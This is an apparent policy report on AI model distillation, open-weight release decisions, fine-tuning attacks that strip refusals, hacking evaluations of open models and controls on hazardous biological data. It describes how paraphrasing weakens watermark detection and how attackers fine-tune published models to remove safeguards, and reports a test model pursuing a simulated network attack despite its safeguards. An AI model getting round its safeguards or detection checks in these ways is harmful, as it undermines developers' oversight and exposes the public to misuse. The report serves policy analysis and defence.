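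A watermark helps to detect copying afterwards. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, and the teacher slightly favours one half, the "green" tokens. A student trained on enough of this text inherits a weak preference for them. The tester has the student write T tokens, counts the green ones (G) and calculates:

z = (G − T ÷ 2) ÷ (√T ÷ 2)

If 51% of a student model's tokens are green, a test on 62,500 tokens gives z = 5, which chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tests. A distiller can weaken the signal by paraphrasing the answers before training. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding American watermarks in many Chinese models. Outsiders could check his claim if the companies let a neutral tester use their watermark keys.

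No single provider can see all of a distillation campaign spread over several companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information on distillation in April, but Anthropic thinks antitrust rules limit what they can tell each other, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Distillers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale describes as much harder to stop. The House committee found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

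### What the law offers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. If a customer breaches the terms, the provider can close the account and sue, but a judgment is hard to enforce against a company in China that used a false name. Someone who only bought saved conversations may never have accepted the terms.

Trade-secret law may offer broader protection. In the United States, people may work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but not by gaining access through misrepresentation. A developer therefore has a stronger claim if the copier used fake accounts. The developer would still have to show that the answers it sells to the public reveal something secret.

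Copyright is a weak basis for stopping this kind of copying, because the US Copyright Office does not recognise copyright in text that a machine wrote without human authorship. A copyright claim would also be awkward for Anthropic, which is defending its own copying of song lyrics for training as fair use against music publishers. One of the publishers' claims exceeds $3 billion.

Chip export rules do not cover the sale of a model's answers. The government can put a company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that makes it harder for the company to buy American technology. Z.AI was already on that list, yet the agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

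Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and to consider blacklisting them or imposing sanctions under a 1977 emergency-powers law, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The bill, H.R. 8283, had not passed by 15 November 2026, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to adopt it. A more modest bipartisan bill from October would develop federal guidance on defending against distillation, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Both bills, like the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed them.

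### Whether distillation should stay lawful

Every major developer uses distillation, often to make a cheaper version of its own model. In July, nearly all the large American AI companies, though not Anthropic or Amazon, signed a public letter asking policymakers not to confuse the technique with misappropriation. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading laboratories and harm everyone else. Fedasiuk would punish large-scale fraud instead.

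Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate in itself. It objects that rivals use false accounts to avoid the cost of research, and that their copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If a competitor can obtain a new skill for a few million dollars, developers have less reason to spend hundreds of millions creating it, or to sell their best models.

A rule against fraud would address much of this complaint without restricting ordinary research. But it wouldn't cover a company that openly buys conversations to train a model, and that model could be just as capable and just as poorly safeguarded. Preventing this would require regulating the trade in conversation data, which would also affect academics and small developers.

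The benefit of enforcement depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying the answers of American models. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of that progress looks too strong. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's own training method. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation helped K3 but notes that an unofficial capability score puts it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, though that trend may include years of distillation. If providers close most of the false accounts, the gap between Chinese and American models over the following year would be better evidence of how much distillation matters.

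## Deciding whether to publish model weights

Encryption, account checks and limits on outgoing data are meant for developers that want to keep their models private, but many developers publish their weights instead. A developer can always publish a closed model later, but can't take it back once it is published.

### What publication changes

The British government tests advanced models through its AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes several benefits of open weights. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to its developer. They can adapt it to a particular task, and no company can change or withdraw it once they depend on it. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

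Open models also tend to be cheap. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its means of preventing misuse. As with a stolen copy, it cannot monitor requests, ban a user, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed or withdraw the model. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot see whether users obey it.

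### Four steps before release

A developer can work towards the decision in four steps:

1. Test the model's dangerous abilities, with its refusals switched off.
2. Fine-tune the model as a determined attacker would, and test it again.
3. Compare the results with what people can already obtain.
4. Choose between closed access, staged release and full release.

The second step matters because attackers can modify a published model. A model that refuses every dangerous request in testing may answer all of them after a little extra training. The third step is to estimate marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. If an equally capable open model is already available, publishing another adds little risk.

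### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI followed most of this procedure before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing time but could not train such a model from scratch.

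The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests held up. The team then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and material from experts, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

The biology training clearly raised the model's scores, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. The fine-tuned model beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

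The hacking training made very little difference. Scores on the hardest competition problems hardly improved, and no version did better than o3. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which extra training on hacking did not fix.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's "High" level. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats or is comparably dangerous in hacking.

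OpenAI was judging its own product, but the test was much more demanding than the usual check of how often a model refuses. The team did not fine-tune the competing open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But the training sets were small and the tools simple, so a real attacker might have made the model more capable than the team did. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach the High level if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace.

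### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Deciding whether to publish a model's weights would be easier if developers could build safeguards that nobody could remove. Researchers have tried to do this by simulating attacks during training, so that the model learns to resist later changes, but most of these safeguards have not lasted. In 2024 Qi and colleagues retested two prominent defences and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. AISI says that people who have the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

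*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, reports one of the better results. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data instead of teaching the model to refuse. Models with 6.9 billion weights then withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That is an improvement, but the attack was small. By the usual approximation, it takes 6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in under nine hours for less than $20. The attacker imagined in OpenAI's study could spend tens of thousands of times as much.

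Until a defence survives attacks on that scale, a developer should assume that a published model will do anything it is capable of doing.

### The weakness of marginal risk

By the standard of marginal risk, gpt-oss was easy to approve because Alibaba had released a higher-scoring open model 11 days earlier. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many test results, gpt-oss scored 140.8, five points below Alibaba's model.

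The standard works less well over a series of releases. The scores below come from the data behind *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

| Open model | Released | Score | Gain over the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 145.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
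| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | April 2026 | 149.9 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.6 | 1.7 |

Each developer could have said that its model was only slightly better than one already available. The four steps add up to 5.8 points, compared with the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. A developer could set a limit in advance, such as how much a model can help novices in biology, and withhold the weights of any model that exceeds it, whatever its competitors have published.

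The comparison should treat a closed model's dangerous abilities as available only to the extent that attackers can get around its safeguards. A developer that compares its model with the full abilities of closed models will underestimate the effect of publishing.

### How far open models trail

To measure the general lag, Edwards and Emberson found the best open model available on each day from January to late May 2026, then looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one, not just come close enough that chance could explain the difference.

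AISI tested hacking ability separately, giving each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this network as a closed model almost seven months older.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
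|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, early 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

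The last row comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so it is hard to tell from these figures whether the gap in hacking is still closing.

American government testers have reached similar conclusions about individual models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but still behind the leading American models. In 2026 CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model when it came out, but was significantly weaker than the best closed models.

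The joint British and American test that found Kimi K3 weak at exploiting software flaws also used The Last Ones. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack the network. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for attackers, so a well-run company would be harder to break into.

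The institutes published these results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot went ahead with the release, under a custom licence. A government that cannot delay a release can warn defenders, but four days give them little time to act.

The true gap may be larger than these lags suggest. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers optimise more for public ones. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, since outside companies that host open models for testers may run them badly.

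Release dates also understate the lead of closed models, because the best ones are not yet on sale. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies spend months testing a finished model before they sell it, while Chinese companies use that time to keep improving theirs.

A more recent test suggests that the gap between open and restricted models is narrow. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals had models break into two simulated corporate networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21, but an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, compared with $17 to $46 with OpenAI.

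### What the lag means for securing closed weights

The lag between closed and open models limits how much misuse a developer can prevent by guarding its weights. Suppose an open model will match a closed one L months after the closed model is finished, and a criminal steals the closed model's weights after s months. For the next L − s months, the criminal has abilities that others lack. After that, anyone can download a similar model. Even perfect security therefore prevents at most L months of misuse for each model.

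Published lags are measured from a model's release, so they exclude any time the developer spent testing it privately. If a company tests a model for three months before selling it, AISI's lag of four to seven months becomes seven to ten. This limit on the value of security applies only to preventing misuse. A developer protecting its business, or a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival state, still benefits from keeping the newest model secure.

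Giving defenders access a few months before others can be valuable. In April 2026, Anthropic gave 13 large companies its restricted Mythos Preview model. According to a study summary reproduced by Mediafax, these companies then each disclosed about 36 more software flaws per month than a comparison group of Chinese firms would suggest, from a base of 29. The increase was only about 40% when compared with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, so some of the difference may be unrelated to the model.

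After someone finds a flaw, developers must write a fix and users must install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. The model succeeded for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can alert attackers to the flaw, so software makers need to shorten the delay before the update reaches users. If an organisation installs updates every three months, that delay alone uses up most of a four-month lead.

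This lead may soon be tested again. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network at a typical cost of $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would bring an open model of similar ability between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will match the biggest recent jumps in ability.

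### Closed, staged or full release

Staged release is a compromise in which the developer first gives the model to a small group, such as security companies and government testers, and delays publishing the weights until they have had time to work with it. OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the full version nine months after the first.

Z.ai used the method for GLM-5.3 in 2026. At first, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). In Z.ai's own tests, the model had outperformed leading American ones at finding known software flaws. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights to complete its safety work. By mid-October, Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as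 the most capable open model for hacking.

The delay was useful only if the partners found and repaired flaws that the model would otherwise have helped attackers exploit. A developer that stages a release should therefore set conditions for each step as well as a date. One condition could be the repair of the serious flaws found so far.

Staged release reduces some dangers more than others. When a model finds software flaws, companies can fix many of them within weeks. But if a model helps people create a pathogen, vaccines and treatments would take much longer to develop and distribute. A few months' delay would do little to reduce that danger, so full release should be limited to a lower level of capability in biology than in hacking.

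### What hosting sites and cloud firms can do

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over them, but other companies can still influence how many people use the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can refuse to host it, require people to identify themselves before downloading it, or take down copies with the safeguards removed. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board.

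Cloud firms have more influence over businesses. Many companies don't want to run a large model themselves, so they pay a cloud firm to do it. That firm can filter requests, keep records and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. Airbnb uses some Chinese models but says it runs them only through approved American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

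A criminal can avoid these checks by renting bare chips and loading the weights onto them. A trillion-weight model fits on 13 H100s, which cost $26 an hour to rent at $2 each, and the cloud firm sees only a small, ordinary job. Smaller models don't need a data centre. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within about a year (*Open-weight models*).

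*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they target the right things. The weights themselves are a poor target because US export rules generally do not cover published information, and even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights. Controls on chips and large-scale hosting are more practical because they limit how many copies of a model someone can run.

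### Government policy

The US government has consistently declined to restrict open weights. In a July 2024 report requested by President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor capabilities and prepare to act if the evidence changed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models.

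American officials now worry mainly about Chinese open models. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report, which found that American businesses use these models widely because they are cheap and adaptable, and because no American open model competes on both price and performance. The report compares their spread to that of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to pay to remove from American telephone networks.

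The committees' chairmen recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In November, the Trump administration was considering a milder rule that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, Hindustan Times reports. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). As of early December 2026, none of these proposals was in force.

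These measures address dependence on China and the risk of hidden flaws in the software that American companies run. They would not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model. Promoting American open models could increase misuse if they became more capable than the Chinese ones.

The EU AI Act places fewer requirements on open models than on closed ones. If a licence lets people freely use, change and share a general-purpose model, and its weights and architecture are public, the developer does not have to supply the usual technical documentation. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

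Several capable open models fall below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Z.ai's GLM-4.7, 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. The European Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

China may start to limit what its companies publish, although the House committees describe open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the Chinese government proposed export controls on some advanced models in October 2026. The draft criteria include 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion weights and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards. Paid access over the internet would remain uncontrolled.

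Kimi K2.5 used only about a seventeenth of that compute, so the leaderboard test could matter more than the FLOP figure. Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November, so it is worth checking whether Beijing has since adopted it. If the final rules require a licence to publish leading models abroad, the gap between open and closed models could widen even if Western governments do nothing.

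### The case for openness and the case for limits

People who favour open release argue that the benefits are certain and widespread, while much of the harm is hypothetical or would happen anyway. Small companies and poorer countries can use open models without depending on a few American firms. Rayan Krishnan, chief executive of Vals, notes that low prices also help companies test and protect their own systems. If one country stops its developers from publishing, users can download another country's models. An American ban in 2025 would have removed gpt-oss and left stronger Chinese models available.

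Those who want limits above some level of capability point out that publication is irreversible. Waiting six months means losing six months of benefits, but releasing a dangerous model early could cause harm for years. The people at risk also have no say in the developer's decision. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries in Import AI (2026) that the gap is shrinking between models that companies can control and a "lawless openly diffused frontier". Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, but AISI, which has no such interest, also stresses that defenders have little time to prepare.

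Some supporters of open models have begun to reconsider. Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after weeks of serious software flaws that people had nicknamed "Black October". Emergency security teams were under strain, but Lambert thought the system seemed to be working. A surge of disclosed flaws is ambiguous evidence about the risk from open models, since defenders using closed models find many of them. Investigations that identify which models attackers used would be more informative.

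The two camps mostly agree about the most and least dangerous models. Few supporters of openness would publish a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, and few supporters of limits object to publishing a model as weak as gpt-oss was. They disagree about how capable a published model may be and who should enforce that limit. One government's limit affects misuse only if developers elsewhere respect a similar one, because attackers will use the best open model from any country. Z.ai's delay and Beijing's draft rules suggest that some agreement on a shared limit may be possible, although China may care more about keeping its technology at home than about preventing misuse.

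## Restricting access to hazardous and sensitive data

A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives away whatever the model learned from its training data. Keeping dangerous material out of that data can make publication safer, but data is the hardest AI input to withhold. Much of it is already public, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall high-risk biological data once it is on the open web. The danger of a dataset also depends on the models people can train on it. Virus measurements that only a few specialists could interpret ten years ago may be more useful today to someone with a capable biology model.

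New data is easier to control because producing biological measurements takes laboratories, money and expertise. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that data controls may therefore be among the most effective ways to limit dangerous biological models, now that computing power and code are widely available.

Developers can keep hazardous science out of their models, and governments and laboratories can limit who obtains new hazardous data. Keeping personal or strategic data from rival states is a separate task, because that data is often harmless in a model but valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

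### Filtering text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on the unfiltered collection and the others on filtered versions of it. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about biological threats.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms typical of research that could help someone make a biological weapon. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed at once. A small language model then classified each remaining document as hazardous or merely about biology. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main collection. Using both stages on the last part of the training data reduced the share removed there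 from 9.4% to 5%.

Filtering took 0.83% of the computation used for training. The share should be smaller for a larger model, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. For a trillion-weight model trained on the same text, the share would be about 0.006%.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On hazardous biology tests that presented each answer without the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

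The text used in that attack cost far more than the computing. Its creators spent over $200,000 on the dataset and the accompanying tests. An attacker who can download a suitable dataset avoids that expense, but one who had to assemble something similar would find the data a bigger obstacle than the chips.

The models in the experiment were weak, which limits how far the result applies to more capable ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they scored about 50% on a public multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers removed the easily guessed questions before comparing the models, but the test still measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack.

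A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The developer of a closed model could benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text by leaving hazardous biology out of the model and connecting the model to a restricted library only for approved researchers.

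Filtering training data seems to work better for limiting what a model knows than for controlling how it behaves. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts from a small part of the training data to help with dangerous science, but needs no such facts to be rude or comply with harmful requests.

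### Models trained on genes and proteins

Some biological models learn from sequences instead of text. Evo 2 is trained on genomes and ESM3 on proteins, and both can predict or generate new sequences. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. ESM3's developers left out viral proteins. Both models did worse when tested on tasks involving viruses, although further training on missing data restored some of Evo 2's ability.

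Leaving hazardous data out of training protects a published model only while that data is hard to obtain. Public databases already hold many virus sequences, so excluding them hinders someone who lacks the skill to retrain a model more than it hinders a specialist. Exclusion could protect more if the missing data were scarce, such as laboratory measurements of what each genetic change does.

### Graded access to new pathogen data

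More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists discussed safety rules for their field. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) then proposed Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. The levels would apply only to newly created data and depend on what a model could learn from it.

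| Level | New data it would cover | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Verified identity |
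| BDL-3 | Data on transmissibility, severity, immune evasion or resistance to treatment in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use; work in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance; work in a secure environment |

At the top two levels, researchers would use the data through a trusted research environment. They send their code to a protected computer that holds the data, and only approved results leave it. The operator checks each user's identity and institution and signs an agreement limiting what the user may do. It also screens the results for dangerous content. Researchers could not remove the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data from the environment, because a model can memorise parts of its training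 set. England's OpenSAFELY already lets scientists analyse health records this way, but similar systems have not yet handled large AI training runs.

The scientist leading a project would choose its level before collecting any data. An institutional or regional committee would review the choice within a guaranteed time, and an independent Pathogen Data Board would review the most worrying experiments. Congress would create the board, whose rules would also bind private companies. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to be independent because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) both funds and oversees much American research. They suggest that the NIH write the first version of the rules if Congress is slow to act.

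Bloomfield and colleagues expect the vast majority of biological data to stay at BDL-0 but give no figure. Virologists would face much broader restrictions than that suggests, because BDL-1 covers every new sequence from a virus that infects animals or plants.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, proposes a similar approach for software in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). The framework would make access stricter for riskier tools, including some that help with vaccine development but could also help design a more harmful virus. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes the two proposals as complementary. Restricting new data would not affect existing tools, and someone could still train a new tool on open data if only tools were controlled.

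### Objections from open science

Scientists share pathogen data to help others develop tests, treatments and vaccines. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines what the proposed levels would have meant at the start of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, but the benefit depends on how quickly someone decides that an outbreak qualifies. Researchers published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus by 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. An exemption tied to that declaration would have come 19 days after the genome. A health agency could instead lift the restrictions provisionally as soon as it suspects an outbreak, and reimpose them on later data if the alarm proves false.

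Researchers also have reason to fear slow committees, since the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide. Applicants have also complained of arbitrary decisions that are difficult or impossible to appeal. The proposal therefore includes fixed deadlines and an independent appeal, though the deadlines will help only if the committees have enough staff to meet them. Secure computing is also expensive, so small laboratories would depend on Congress to fund a shared system.

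The levels may be drawn in the wrong places. They are based on the assumption that measurements of a virus's behaviour are more dangerous than its sequence alone, but some models already predict a virus's fitness from its sequence alone. If larger models can learn enough from sequences, restricting access to measurements will achieve less. Bloomfield and colleagues call the categories preliminary and want experiments that add or remove particular types of training data and test the resulting models.

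An American rule also would not stop a laboratory abroad from publishing the same kind of data, so in the long run the proposal depends on other countries with major biology laboratories adopting similar rules.

Restricting some data could make models and other data easier to share. If the data needed to retrain a filtered model is hard to get, developers can publish the model with less risk. Access rules could also make data easier to find and combine. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes American biological data as highly siloed and often in incompatible formats, which already holds back research.

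The case for restriction is stronger at BDL-3 and BDL-4 than at BDL-1. A new virus sequence usually adds little to the large public collections, and releasing it quickly may help doctors. Measurements of what makes a human virus more dangerous are much rarer, and fewer people need them. A government could therefore begin by restricting the top two levels and extend the rules only if tests show that ordinary sequences add substantially to a model's dangerous abilities.

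### The US rule on bulk personal data

A foreign intelligence service can use personal data to identify officials, blackmail them or follow their movements, with or without AI. The Justice Department's *Data Security* overview also lists AI development among the uses the department wants to prevent, and describes the department's programme as "effectively export controls". The programme's rule has applied since 8 April 2025, with audit and reporting duties since October 2025. It was still in the official code on 15 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*.

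The rule covers transactions that would give six countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. A foreign company counts as tied to one of them if it is based there or if the government or another covered party owns at least half of it. The Justice Department sets these thresholds for bulk data:

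| Type of data | Counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 US persons |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's proteins or gene activity | 1,000 US persons |
| Fingerprints, face images and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location | 1,000 US devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 US persons |
| Certain personal identifiers, such as social security numbers linked to names | 100,000 US persons |

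Companies must add up their transactions with the same foreign party over the previous 12 months, as UNC Greensboro's *Department of Justice Bulk Sensitive Data Regulations and Data Security Program* explains. An American laboratory that sends a Chinese company 60 people's genomes in January and another 60 in June exceeds the limit. When a dataset contains several types of data, the lowest limit applies to all of it. The limits apply even if the names are removed or the data is encrypted.

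The rule bans selling bulk data to covered parties, and bans almost any deal that would give them access to bulk genomic data or the human samples it comes from. It allows contracts with suppliers, employees and investors that involve other bulk data, but only if security measures keep covered parties from reaching it. Other duties for such contracts include a written compliance programme, an annual independent audit and keeping records for ten years (White & Case, 2026). An American company that sells data to a buyer in any other foreign country must forbid resale to the six countries. Deliberate violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison, according to National Law Review's *Data Left on the Cutting Room Floor*.

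Two exclusions matter for AI. The rule does not cover data already in a free, open repository, so a Chinese developer can still download published genomes. It also excludes trade secrets and other information unrelated to individuals, so a company's chip designs or a laboratory's chemical measurements need protection under other laws. The rule covers any quantity of data on the location of sensitive government sites or data marketed as being about federal staff.

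It is unclear how well the government enforces the rule. In August 2026, White & Case called enforcement "active", while *Closing the Front Door* (Licata 2026) said the programme appeared to have stalled. Both sources have an interest, since law firms sell compliance advice and Licata, who helped run the programme at the Justice Department, wants more funding for it. Licata's evidence is more specific: the administration's budget request for 2027 included nothing for the programme, which the department had said would cost about $15 million a year, and the department had not yet brought a civil case.

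Data has been easy to buy. In 2023 researchers at Duke University posed as foreign buyers and bought records on nearly 30,000 members of the US armed forces for 12 to 32 cents each. Thirty-three brokers reported in California filings for 2025 that they had sold or shared data with parties tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. These reports are grounds for investigation but don't prove violations, because some of the transactions may have come before the rule took effect or fallen below its thresholds.

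### Deciding how to release one dataset

Suppose a laboratory has linked several thousand sequences of a human respiratory virus to measurements of how easily each variant spreads. It must choose whether to publish the data openly, limit access to registered users, or keep the data closed.

The laboratory first assigns the dataset a level. Transmissibility data on a human virus belongs in BDL-3. If some variants spread better than known natural strains and the virus is from a family that could cause a pandemic, the dataset belongs in BDL-4. These levels are only a proposal and no law requires the laboratory to use them, so it must also check its funder's conditions. It should ask someone outside the project to confirm the classification, because the project's scientists gain from publishing. Ideally, that review would have happened before they collected the data.

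The laboratory then checks whether the bulk-data rule applies. Schellman's *Why Data Protection Is Now a National Security Matter* notes that the rule's definition of human biological data excludes pathogen data found within it. The rule therefore does not cover virus sequences alone. But if the files also contain the genomes of 150 American patients, the laboratory cannot give a Chinese partner access to them. It should separate the patient data in any case, since most users will not need it.

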